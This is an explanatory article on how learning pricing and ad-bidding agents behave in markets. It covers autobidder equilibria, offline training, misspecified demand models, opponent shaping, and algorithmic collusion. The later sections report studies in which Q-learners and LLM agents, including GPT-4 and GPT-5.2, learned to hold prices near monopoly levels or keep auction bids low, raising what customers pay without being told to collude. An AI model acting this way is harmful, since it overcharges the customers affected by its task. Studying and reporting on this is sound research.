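The method's estimates closely matched the results from a second set of pages, where reserves were cut by about 18%. The random changes slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This check covers only immediate effects, though. The same advertisers were bidding on both sets of pages, so the comparison couldn't show how they would respond if Bing changed every page.

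### The slower loop through advertisers

To estimate the advertisers' response, Bottou and colleagues assume that each advertiser knows the expected number of clicks Y(b) and the expected cost Z(b) of every bid b. It chooses the bid that maximizes V · Y(b) − Z(b), where V is the value of a click. They assume that the market is at a Nash equilibrium, where no advertiser can gain by changing its bid alone, and that the search engine changes its settings slowly enough to keep it there. At an advertiser's best bid, one more click costs exactly what it is worth:

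V = (dZ/db) / (dY/db).

For example, suppose a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser 5 more clicks and cost it $15 more. If the advertiser chose not to raise its bid, a click must be worth about $3 to it.

The engine needs to vary bids to measure these slopes, but it can't raise them at random, because advertisers might pay more than they had agreed to. It can vary the predicted click rates instead. Since each ad's score is its bid times its predicted click rate, this has the same effect on which ads appear.

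With the values of V, the engine can calculate how each advertiser's bid b_a would respond to a small change in a setting θ. The full effect on an outcome Q, such as clicks per page, is then

dQ/dθ = ∂Q/∂θ + Σ_a (∂Q/∂b_a)(db_a/dθ).

The first term is the immediate effect, which the reserve experiment measured. The sum adds the effect of each advertiser's new bid.

Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. Advertisers whose ads rarely appear can't know what other bids would bring them, and the calculation leaves out companies that might start bidding. It would also overestimate the value of a click to the autobidder with the limit on average cost. That autobidder bid $3 for clicks worth $2.10. At a bid of $3, one more click costs about $3, so the formula would put the value of a click at $3.

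### Bids that never settle

The equilibrium analysis also assumes that bids settle. In 2019 Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur studied when this happens for bidders with budgets in repeated second-price auctions. *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) describes their method, *adaptive pacing*, as optimal for that setting. A bidder with $100 for 1,000 auctions aims to average 10 cents per auction. It lowers its multiplier after spending more than that and raises it slightly after spending less. If all bidders do this, their multipliers converge as long as each bidder's spending depends, roughly, more on its own multiplier than on everyone else's.

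This result is for bidders that maximize value minus payments. Paes Leme and colleagues studied autobidders that maximize value as long as it covers their payments. Let U_i(m) be bidder i's value minus its payments when m lists everyone's multipliers. Each bidder raises its multiplier when U_i is positive and lowers it when U_i is negative:

dm_i/dt = U_i(m).

With two bidders, the multipliers always settle if they stay bounded, though the starting point can affect where. With three bidders, they can cycle forever. In one example, each bidder has a favorite item that it values at about 2 and a second choice that it values at about 1. Bidder 1's second choice is bidder 2's favorite, bidder 2's is bidder 3's, and bidder 3's is bidder 1's. Each usually wins its favorite, at a price set by the bidder who has it as a second choice. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and lowers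 its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, so bidder 1 pays more and has to lower its multiplier. The same steps then repeat with raises and cuts swapped, which leads bidder 1 to raise its multiplier again.

If the desk agent were bidder 1, it would see its costs rise and fall while the shoppers and the other bidders' targets stayed the same. Bidder 3's increase would look like an outside change, although it was partly a delayed response to the agent's own bids. The agent could end the cycle by keeping its multiplier fixed, because the other two bidders would then settle for the same reason as in the two-bidder case.

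Larger markets can behave in more complicated ways. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated nine bidders whose multipliers followed a regular pattern that never exactly repeated. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that autobidding can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until long-range forecasts become useless. This can happen with only two bidders and two items if the bidders adjust in large steps.

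The payment rule also affects whether bids settle. In a simulation by Paes Leme and colleagues, they settled once the price gave about 15% weight to the winner's own bid and 85% to the second-highest bid. Under a pure first-price rule, these bidders' bids always settle.

Even when bids settle, they can settle at more than one equilibrium. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (Mou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three bidders and ten impressions. The first bidder's multiplier is 0.66 in one equilibrium and 1.02 in another, though the budgets and values are the same and everyone spends their whole budget in both. The total value the bidders receive differs by 5.2%.

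These markets are constructed examples with fixed values. They prove that prices can move when nothing outside the auction has changed, but not that real ad markets often behave this way. Unstable bids also don't necessarily make a market very wasteful. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) proves that, whether or not the bids converge, a common form of pacing achieves at least half of the best possible total value, counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget.

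### Bidders trained on old auctions

Experimenting in live auctions can waste money, so developers often train bidders *offline*, on logs of past auctions. A simple way to test a new bidder is to replay a log with everyone else's bids unchanged. Suppose a rival bid $1.50 for each of 100 clicks. In the replay, a new bidder wins them all by bidding $1.60. In a live market, the rival would have money left, so its pacing might raise its bid above $1.60. The new bidder would then win far fewer clicks than the replay predicted.

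Live tests at Alibaba show that offline scores can mislead. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) compared ten bidding policies in a simulator with fixed market prices and then in live auctions. The simulator's best policy came ninth in the live auctions, 2.5% below the baseline, and its worst policy beat the baseline there by 3.8%. Fixed prices may not be the only reason, because the simulator also left out the first stage of the real auction, which narrows about a million advertisers to about a hundred.

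Newer tests let rivals respond to an agent's bids. The usual test on AuctionNet's data replaces one advertiser at a time while the others repeat their recorded bids. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets all 48 advertisers bid at once, and reports that existing methods had limited success under these conditions. The test also needed a minimum price to stop the bidders from pushing prices down together, a problem that a replay can't reveal because the recorded bids can't fall.

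Yang, Zuo and Kim also used responsive rivals to test how bidders cope with a change in the market. When they raised the rivals' budgets by 10%, the score of a Decision Transformer, a model that learns from logged sequences of bids, fell by 22.6%. The score of a simple feedback controller fell by 9.0%, and that of their own method, which updates its forecasts at every step, fell by 7.2%. The test shows that a bidder trained on logs can be fragile when its rivals change. Because the experimenters made that change, the test doesn't measure how much a bidder's own actions lower its score.

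How much a bidder can learn offline depends partly on how varied the logged bids are. Yang, Zuo and Kim expect enough variety in practice, because pacing, experiments and differences between advertisers change the multipliers. But *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports that many real logs come from a single fixed policy. Variety from pacing can also be misleading. If a controller lowers its bids whenever clicks become expensive, its log will pair low multipliers with high prices, even though the low multipliers didn't cause the high prices.

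One remedy is to keep the new bidder's behavior close to what the logs cover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Meta trained a bidder with a penalty that keeps it from overvaluing bids missing from its training data. But the survey notes that nobody can evaluate such a bidder without a live test. *HOBA* (2026) trains several bidders offline and uses live data only to learn which to use.

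Mou, Huo and colleagues instead collected new data in live auctions, by randomly varying bids within a narrow range around those of a policy already known to be safe. The prices in these data include any response from rivals during the trial. But one small advertiser hardly moves the market, so you can't use its trial to predict what will happen if the platform gives the same bidder to thousands of advertisers at once.

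## Learning a false demand curve from data one has influenced

To set a price, a seller has to know how many sales it would lose by charging more. It usually estimates this from its past sales, but those also depend on the discounts it offered and the prices its rivals charged. A model that leaves out something that affects the data is *misspecified*. An agent using such a model may mistake the missing effect for a fact about its customers. For example, if the desk agent and its rival raised their prices in the same weeks, the agent could wrongly conclude that offices hardly care about price.

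### The spiral-down effect

Airlines can make this mistake when they sell the same seats at two fares. They have to decide how many seats to protect, or hold back for customers who will pay the full fare. Under Littlewood's rule, a standard method, an airline protects one more seat as long as the full fare, multiplied by the chance of selling that seat at the full fare, exceeds the cheap fare. An airline certain of 60 full-fare customers therefore protects 60 seats.

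Suppose a plane has 100 seats, and tickets cost $300 or $100. Each flight attracts 20 people who buy only full-fare tickets, 40 who buy only cheap ones, and 40 flexible customers who would pay $300 but take a cheap ticket if they can get one. On the first flight, the airline offers no cheap tickets and sells 60 at full fare. On the second, it reserves 60 seats for full-fare customers and offers the other 40 for $100, expecting an extra $4,000. But flexible customers buy half of the cheap tickets, so full-fare sales fall to 40. The airline interprets this as weaker demand for full-fare tickets and reserves only 40 seats for them on the third flight.

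| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 60 | $18,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 | $16,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $15,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 25 | $14,500 |
| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 20 | $14,000 |

Each cheap ticket brings in $100 but half the time loses the airline a $300 sale, so on average the airline loses $50. The decline stops when the airline protects 20 seats and sells exactly 20 full-fare tickets. Its forecast then matches its sales, but it earns $4,000 less per flight than at the start. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) sets out the conditions under which this happens.

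An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example with random demand. The airline believes that about 75 customers want only cheap tickets and 75 want only full-fare ones, but in fact a third of the 150 would buy either. The best policy protects 95 of the plane's 100 seats. The airline's initial model leads it to protect 70, but as it updates the model with its own sales, that number falls to the worst possible level. With fares of $100 and $70, a flight would earn roughly $9,600 under the best policy, $9,100 under the initial model and $7,100 after the updates.

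The airline needs to estimate how full-fare sales depend on the number of seats it protects. Counting the customers it turned away would not fix the problem, because a flexible customer who has bought a cheap ticket is never counted as a lost full-fare sale. In the small example, the airline can make the estimate from the first two flights. When it protected 40 fewer seats, it sold 20 fewer full-fare tickets, so each cheap ticket displaced half a full-fare one on average. The desk agent could make the airline's mistake with a weekly batch of discounted desks, by assuming that no office that used the discount would have paid full price.

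### When the rival's price is missing

A seller can also misread the effects of a rival's actions. Let p be the desk agent's price and r the rival's, both in hundreds of dollars, and suppose that the shop sells

q = 10 − 2p + r

desks a week. The rival's sales follow the same formula with the two prices swapped, and neither seller has any costs. The agent's best price is then (10 + r)/4, which is $350 if the rival charges $400. If both sellers price this way, they end up at 10/3, or $333. These prices form a Nash equilibrium, so $333 is called the *Nash price*, and each seller earns $2,222 a week there. If they set prices jointly, they would both charge $500, the *joint monopoly price*, and earn $2,500 each.

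Now suppose the agent leaves r out and fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. Let ρ be the slope of the rival's price against its own, so that in weeks when the agent charged $10 more, the rival charged 10ρ dollars more on average. In statistical terms, ρ is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of p. With p̄ and r̄ for the average prices, the agent's line is

q = (10 + r̄ − ρp̄) − (2 − ρ)p.

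The true slope is 2, but the agent estimates it as 2 − ρ. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose the agent charged $390 in one period and $410 in another, while the rival happened to charge $395 and $405. The shop sold an average of 6.15 desks a week in the first period and 5.85 in the second, so a $20 increase seems to reduce weekly sales by 0.3. Sales would have fallen by 0.4 if the rival had stayed at $400.

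The best price on a straight line is the intercept divided by twice the slope. If both sellers use this method and settle at the same price, then p̄ and r̄ both equal p, and

p = [10 + (1 − ρ)p] / [2(2 − ρ)], which gives p = 10/(3 − ρ).

So they settle at $333 if ρ is 0, $400 if it is 0.5 and $500 if it is 1. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) derive the results for 0 and 1 in the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*. The $333 is the Nash price, which the sellers reach even though both models are wrong, because the intercept accounts for the rival's average price and the estimated slope is correct. The $500 is the joint monopoly price. If the two prices usually move in opposite directions, ρ is negative and the sellers settle below the Nash price.

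An agent that has settled at $400 sees no sign of a mistake, because its line predicts 6 sales a week and it makes 6. But if the rival stays at $400, the agent could earn $2,450 by charging $350, $50 more than it earns now. Unlike the airline's mistake, this one benefits the sellers when both make it. Each earns $2,400 instead of the $2,222 they would earn at the Nash price, and customers pay more.

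### A response or a coincidence

The flatter line can be correct. Suppose the rival matches half of every change in the agent's price. When the agent cuts its price from $400 to $350, the rival goes to $375, and the shop sells 6.75 desks instead of 7. The agent then earns about $2,363, $37 less than before. In this market, a slope of 1.5 correctly describes how the agent's price affects sales because it includes the effect of the rival's response, so the agent is right to stay at $400.

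The same records and the same line would mislead the agent if the rival hadn't been responding to its prices. Both sellers may have raised prices when steel became more expensive, or the agent may have been following the rival. Either way, the rival won't change its price when the agent cuts its own, and the cut will earn $50 a week. The movement in the rival's price is self-caused if the rival was responding to the agent and an outside shift if it wasn't. The correlation is the same in both cases, and the agent may never be able to tell from past records which one it is in.

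Economists have long studied sellers who assume that rivals will match part of any price change, an assumption they call a *conjectural variation*. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, show that sellers can end up pricing as if they held such an assumption even when they don't. In their model, each seller tries prices slightly above and below a central price, fits a line to the results and moves its central price part of the way toward the best price on that line. If the sellers' experiments coincide and they can't see each other's prices, they settle on the prices that sellers who expected a response would choose, although none of them responds to the others.

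Sellers' price experiments can coincide without any agreement between them. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can send it requests, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at regular times. Many sellers also use the same repricing services, some of which reset prices at night. On sale days such as Black Friday, many sellers change prices at once. If the desk agent and its rival both test a discount on the last weekend of every month, each will underestimate how much its customers care about price.

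### Where the rival's effect ends up

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies two sellers who each estimate demand as if they had no competitor. Other researchers had suggested that such models might still account for competition, because the data come from a competitive market. Cooper and colleagues found that whether they do depends on what the sellers already know.

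Suppose the desk agent and its rival both know that the slope is 2 and estimate only the intercept. If both charge $500, each sells 5 desks and, with prices in hundreds of dollars, calculates an intercept of 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. This estimate is too high by the rival's price, so the agent overestimates how many people want desks but responds correctly to the rival's current price. The sellers next charge $375, then $344 and $336, and they end up at the Nash price.

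If the sellers instead know that the intercept is 10 and estimate only the slope, they both reach the joint monopoly price in one step. At $333 each seller makes 6.67 sales, which is 3.33 fewer than the intercept, so it concludes that it loses one sale for each $100 in price. The true figure is two, but with the intercept fixed, the estimated slope also includes the effect of the rival's price. Each seller therefore raises its price to $500.

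When sellers have to estimate both numbers, which is the realistic case, the result depends on their first few prices. Hansen and colleagues, summarizing these results, call this case "anything goes", since prices can end up above or below the Nash price. But Cooper and colleagues' sellers don't experiment, and a well-chosen starting history can hold them at a given price. The result therefore doesn't show which prices are likely.

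### How separate sellers come to move together

*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) describes one way the correlation can arise. Each seller ignores the others and sets its price with a bandit algorithm. Like RAW-UCB for email lists, the algorithm adds an allowance to the average profit from each price and picks the price with the highest total.

Suppose that the desk agent and its rival choose only between $333 and $500, and that sales have no random variation. Each tries both prices once. Their records are then identical, whether or not they tried the prices in the same order. Because they use the same algorithm, they charge the same price from then on. Each therefore ends up comparing the $2,500 it earns when both charge $500 with the $2,222 it earns when both charge $333. A seller would earn $2,778 by charging $333 while its rival charged $500, but this never happens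 after the first two rounds. Hansen and colleagues prove that in such a case the share of rounds at the low price falls to zero.

Random variation in sales breaks up this pattern because it gives the sellers different records. In simulations with 91 possible prices, a Nash price of $0.40 and a joint monopoly price of $0.80, the median price after two million rounds was $0.47 when sales were noisiest and $0.75 when they were least noisy. The sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the least noisy ones. A different algorithm, which picks a random price 1% of the time, ended up at $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level.

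Hansen and colleagues also examined price records for 830 products on Amazon. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices tended to be close to either 0 or 1. When demand for a product was steadier, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, these prices tended to be more strongly correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the simulations, but the researchers couldn't see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and two sellers with the same supplier would also tend to raise their prices together.

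*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that sellers can create the correlation themselves, even if they start with independent random prices. (A *supra-competitive* price is one above the Nash price.) The sellers experiment for a while, then stop. In each later period, they fit a line to all their past prices and sales and charge the price that would be best if the line were correct.

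Suppose both sellers in the desk market spend ten weeks trying prices around $250, with a standard deviation of $10 and no correlation between the two sellers' prices. At first both find the correct slope of 2 and raise their price to $312.50. The agent expects to lose 1.25 sales a week from this increase, but it loses only half that because the rival's increase sends it some customers. When each seller adds this week to its records, its customers seem much less sensitive to price. The next three prices are $433, $489 and $495.

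Baek and colleagues prove that this can persist. Once both sellers are charging more than their own past averages, neither can be the first to drop back below its average, so they keep recording weeks in which both prices were high. If the sellers start with the same average price, anywhere below the Nash price, and experiment very little, they end up at the joint monopoly price. If they start between the Nash price and the joint monopoly price, they stay roughly where they are.

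More varied experiments weaken the effect. With a standard deviation of $50 instead of $10, the second price in the example would be $326, not $433. The sellers' starting prices also matter. The main theorem covers sellers who begin with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price. For two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting prices meet this condition. Chance matters most when sellers start near the Nash price. In one set of simulations that started just below it, about a quarter of the runs stayed close to it and the rest moved close to the joint monopoly price.

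To test a more realistic market, Baek and colleagues simulated 801 rental homes in the Boston area, using an existing model of how renters choose. Each home had its own seller, who ignored the others. After 50 periods of experiments and 450 of ordinary pricing, the median rent was above the Nash benchmark for most starting rents. When the experiments centered on rents 20% above or below the benchmark, most of the increase appeared within the first 50 periods of ordinary pricing. These results show that the effect doesn't depend on straight-line demand or on having only two sellers. The simulation cannot show whether Boston's landlords overcharge, because the researchers chose the landlords' costs so that actual rents would be the Nash benchmark.

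### Sellers that keep experimenting

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, are much less worried about high prices. They call sellers that leave out rivals' prices *oblivious* and sellers that include them *informed*. Both fit a line to all their past data and add a small random change to every price they set.

If oblivious sellers make their random price changes smaller over time, their average prices settle, but a range of outcomes is possible. In simulations where two sellers shrank the changes at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price. If the changes never shrink, prices converge to the Nash price, apart from the changes themselves. The proof requires the changes to be large relative to the rivals' effects on each other, but in the simulations prices converged even when the changes were far smaller than that.

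Wu and Zeevi call the cost of permanent experiments an "exploration tax". In the desk market, random price changes of $20 up or down cost the agent $8 a week, and changes of $50 cost it $50 a week. An informed seller doesn't have to keep paying this tax, because it can estimate the rival's effect separately and shrink its experiments over time. When informed and oblivious sellers share a market, the informed ones earn what they would at the Nash price and the oblivious ones earn less. Wu and Zeevi conclude that each seller does better by including its rivals' prices in its demand model, and that the high prices in earlier work are best seen as "failures to learn".

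Wu and Zeevi argue that an oblivious seller has a reason to keep experimenting even if a high price suits everyone, because the seller who experiments more gets the better estimate. The slope ρ equals the correlation between the two prices, multiplied by the spread of the rival's price and divided by the spread of the agent's own. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the agent's prices vary twice as much as the rival's. Then ρ is 0.25 for the agent and 1 for the rival, so the rival makes a much larger error. The rival can correct this by varying its prices more, which gives the agent a reason to do the same.

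This argument explains why one seller would gain by learning more, but the sellers as a group might still prefer that neither did. When both charge $400, each earns more than two informed sellers would at the Nash price. If the agent becomes informed and cuts its price to $350, it gains $50 a week and the rival loses $200. Modeling rivals is then like undercutting them, because each seller gains by doing it even if both end up earning less.

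### Which assumptions explain the disagreement

Most of these results fit together once we ask how much of the variation in a seller's price is independent of its rival's. If two similar sellers' prices have a shared part that moves both and an independent part, then

ρ = shared variation / (shared variation + independent variation).

Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting, so the independent part stops growing while joint price increases add to the shared part. In the ten-week example, ρ goes from 0 to 0.97 in two steps. Wu and Zeevi's persistent sellers add independent variation every week, which eventually outweighs any joint movement. Cooper and colleagues' sellers never experiment, so any chance correlation in their first prices can last.

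The outcome also depends on how much history the sellers use. Light and Wang's sellers estimate demand only from their latest batch of experiments, during which their central prices stay fixed. Their estimates therefore exclude earlier joint price movements, and independent experiments lead to the Nash price. Baek and colleagues' sellers keep data from every week, including weeks when both prices jumped.

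A small shop can reach high prices much faster than it can correct the false demand curve that supports them. In the ten-week example, the sellers came within $11 of the joint monopoly price in three weeks. If they then began making random changes of $20 every week, they would need about 190 weeks, or more than three and a half years, before the independent variation matched the shared variation, and ρ would still be 0.5. As their prices fell together, they would add more shared variation and slow the correction further. An oblivious shop that wants to learn its true demand curve would do better to make larger random changes for a few weeks and discard the older data.

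### What recording the rival's price can fix

The desk agent has the easier option of looking up the rival's price online and adding it to the model. This works only if the two prices have sometimes moved separately. If they were always equal, the formulas 10 − 2p + r and 10 − 3p + 2r would fit the records equally well but lead to different prices. The agent would then have to change its own price at random so that the two prices differed.

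Recording some rivals' prices but not others' can also cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent tracks a large online store but not a small local shop, and all three sellers' prices vary by similar amounts. The store's price has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other two, and the agent's price has a correlation of 0.3 with the local shop's. In weeks when the store charges the same price, the local shop's price tends to be about $3.70 lower when the agent's is $10 higher. The agent would overestimate how much its customers care about price and charge too little. Light and Wang show that small sellers who all watch one major seller can end up charging less than the Nash price in this way.

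Even a complete record of prices doesn't show the agent how a rival will react. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers forecast each rival's next price from the average of its past prices, so they don't consider that their own next price might change the rival's. An informed agent charging $400 would learn the correct slope of 2 and cut its price to $350. If the rival matches half of every price change, this cut loses $37 a week. The loss could be larger if the rival has learned to punish price cuts.

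## Agents that expect rivals to respond

Suppose the desk agent and its rival both charge $500, the joint monopoly price, and each earn $2,500 a week. If the agent cuts its price to $333, it earns $2,778 in the first week, while the rival earns $1,667. If the rival never reacts, the agent keeps earning the extra $278 every week. But if the rival copies the cut a week later, both earn $2,222 a week from then on. The agent gains $278 once and loses $278 in every later week, so it would have done better to stay at $500.

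The sellers in the previous section charged high prices because they misjudged their customers. These two could understand demand perfectly and still charge $500, because each expects the other to respond to a price cut.

### Why a learning rival is a moving environment

A rival with a fixed rule, such as copying last week's price, is easy to plan for, because the agent only has to add last week's prices to its state. A rival that learns will change its rule, and it learns partly from the agent's own prices. Suppose the rival ignores the agent's discount in March, loses sales, and matches the next discount within a day. The agent's March records are then a poor guide to how the rival will respond in June, because the agent's own discount led the rival to change its rule.

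Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that standard learning agents treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment. The researchers studied such agents in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The choice between $333 and $500 has this form. Agents that simply adjusted their policies toward higher reward usually learned to defect.

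The method in the paper, LOLA, adds a forecast of what the opponent will learn next. Let θ¹ and θ² be the two agents' policy parameters, and V¹ and V² their expected rewards. LOLA assumes that the opponent will take one step toward higher reward,

Δθ² = η ∇_{θ²}V²(θ¹, θ²),

where ∇ is the slope and η sets the size of the step. The agent then tries to maximize V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its own reward after the opponent has taken that step. For small steps, it changes its parameters in the direction

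∇_{θ¹}V¹ + η (∇_{θ²}V¹)ᵀ ∇_{θ¹}∇_{θ²}V².

The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much the opponent's parameters affect the agent's reward by how much the agent affects the opponent's next learning step. Methods that influence another agent's learning in this way are called *opponent shaping*.

In the desk market, each policy can be a single price. With prices in hundreds of dollars, the agent earns p(10 − 2p + r), so its ordinary slope is 10 − 4p + r. The rival's slope is 10 − 4r + p. If η is 0.25, the rival moves straight to its best price each week, and a $100 increase by the agent leads it to charge $25 more. The second term is then 0.25p, so the agent charges more than it otherwise would. It settles at $357 and the rival at $339. Compared with both charging the Nash price of $333, the agent earns about $10 more a week and the rival earns $80 more.

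This gain depends on correctly forecasting how the rival learns. If the rival keeps its price at $333 whatever the agent does, the same calculation leads the agent to charge $356 and lose about $10 a week. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the opponent's policy from its behavior, but the agent still has to assume how the opponent learns.

A seller whose policy is a single price can't threaten its rival. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues let each policy depend on both players' previous moves, and two LOLA agents learned something close to *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. They describe this as cooperation out of self-interest, which it is for the players. In the desk market, though, tit-for-tat would keep both sellers at $500, and customers would pay more because the sellers cooperated.

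### Looking further ahead

LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the opponent also uses LOLA. In the desk market, each seller would expect the other to match 25% of a price change, but a LOLA seller would match about 27%. The two would settle at $364. *COLA* (2022) shows that the mismatch disappears if each seller models the other as a LOLA learner, then as a learner that models LOLA learners, and so on, as long as the result converges.

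LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Learning with Learning Awareness using Meta-Values* replaces the single step with a discounted sum of rewards over many future learning steps. The longer horizon matters for a seller whose rival needs several months to learn that price cuts are unprofitable.

Another successor, Advantage Alignment, fits into standard reinforcement learning. An *advantage* measures how much better an action turns out than the agent's usual result in that situation. For two agents, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the agent's advantage A¹ at time t with

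A¹_t + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹_k) A²_t,

where A² is the opponent's advantage, γ discounts with time and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the agent has recently done better than usual, the sum is positive, and the formula favors actions that also benefit the opponent. If it has done worse, the formula favors actions that hurt the opponent. A seller trained this way would tend to reward a rival for high prices and punish it for low ones.

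Shaping a language model takes a different kind of training, because few agents can inspect a rival model's parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) organizes play into trials of several episodes. The opponent updates its policy after each episode, while the shaping agent sees a short written summary of both agents' actions so far in the trial. The shaping agent can therefore learn how its early moves affect the opponent's later ones without calculating any gradients.

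### Learning to punish by trial and error

Sellers can learn to retaliate without any built-in forecast of their rival's learning. The best-known demonstration is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used *Q-learning*, an older method in which the agent keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. After charging price p in situation s and earning profit π, it updates the entry:

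Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max_{p′} Q(s′, p′)],

where s′ is the next situation, α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit.

In the main market, two sellers offered similar products and chose from 15 prices. Each remembered both sellers' latest prices, so its table covered 225 situations. The value of a price cut depends on the situation that follows, in which the rival has seen the cut. If the rival tends to respond with a low price, the cut loses value and the seller learns to avoid it.

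Calvano and colleagues measured the *profit gain*, the share of the gap between Nash profit and joint monopoly profit that the sellers closed. It was typically between 70% and 90%. In the desk market, a gain of 80% would mean $2,444 a week for each seller.

Sellers who misjudge demand can also earn high profits, so high profit alone doesn't prove that these sellers had learned to retaliate. To test for retaliation, the researchers waited until the sellers' behavior had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back over several periods. A seller could have profited by undercutting a rival that didn't respond, but because the rival retaliated, staying at the high price made sense.

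Training took hundreds of thousands of periods, and at one price a week, 500,000 periods would take the desk agent about 9,600 years. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also notes that competitors can easily exploit such algorithms. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which the high prices depended on how the algorithms explored, how the researchers set them up, and whether the sellers used the same algorithm.

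Competition between other learning algorithms often drives prices down. Bichler and colleagues ran every pairing of seven algorithms, not including Q-learning, for ten million periods in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. One of the seven was UCB, a bandit algorithm of the kind that kept prices high in Hansen and colleagues' simulations. Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in five of the seven with it. Another of the algorithms explicitly maximizes long-run reward, so that objective alone isn't enough to produce high prices.

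### Language models that fear price wars

Language models don't need a long training period in each new market. In a paper updated in August 2026, Fish and colleagues put pairs of them in a market like Calvano's. Each agent received its own costs, a price ceiling, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods. It then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The instructions didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was a computer program.

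The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt added that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the undercutting prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. GPT-4 played 21 runs of 300 periods with each. At a unit cost of 1, the Nash price was 1.47 and the joint monopoly price was 1.92. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the undercutting prompt. They were significantly higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the joint monopoly price.

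When the two agents had different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A seller that avoids price wars can therefore earn less than a rival that doesn't.

To test whether concern about price wars raised prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in finished runs. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. They erased the agent's other notes in both tests, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Both effects were small, less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

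The agents also responded to each other's prices. With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 10 cents less after its rival charged $1 less, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next period. If the rival's cut lasted, the response would build up to about 20 cents. In the desk market, an agent whose rival matched 20% of each price change would have reason to charge only $357, far below the joint monopoly price. The average response looks too weak to explain near-monopoly prices by itself. The agents may have expected a much harsher response to a large cut, but the prices they chose don't show how they would have reacted to one.

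When Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to tell the agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents also wrote about price wars more often, although in theory agents that care less about the future should fear retaliation less.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test of the profit prompt with GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the Nash level to the joint monopoly level. Calvano's Q-learners got further, but they took hundreds of thousands of periods, while GPT-5.2 took 300.

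The desk agent could face the same problem when it buys ads. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 bidders compete in repeated first-price auctions for an item that both valued at v. If the bidders compete fully, each bids v and earns nothing. They earned an average of 0.115v each when told that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.006v when told that higher bids win more often. If both had bid almost nothing, they would have earned about 0.5v each, so even the higher average was far below the most they could have earned together.

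### What the agent gets to see

Bichler and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the software around the model. One version of their agent saw the full list of recent prices, including the rival's, and set a single price every period. Another saw only a summary of its own results and chose probabilities for 21 possible prices every 25 or 50 periods. The software then used those probabilities to draw each period's price at random.

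In the market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers, two agents of the first kind kept prices high, leaving customers with 15% of the total gains from trade. Two agents of the second kind moved toward the Nash price, and customers got 95%.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market like Calvano's. Having the agent choose probabilities instead of a price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the Nash price. With both changes and less frequent decisions, prices were only 13% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

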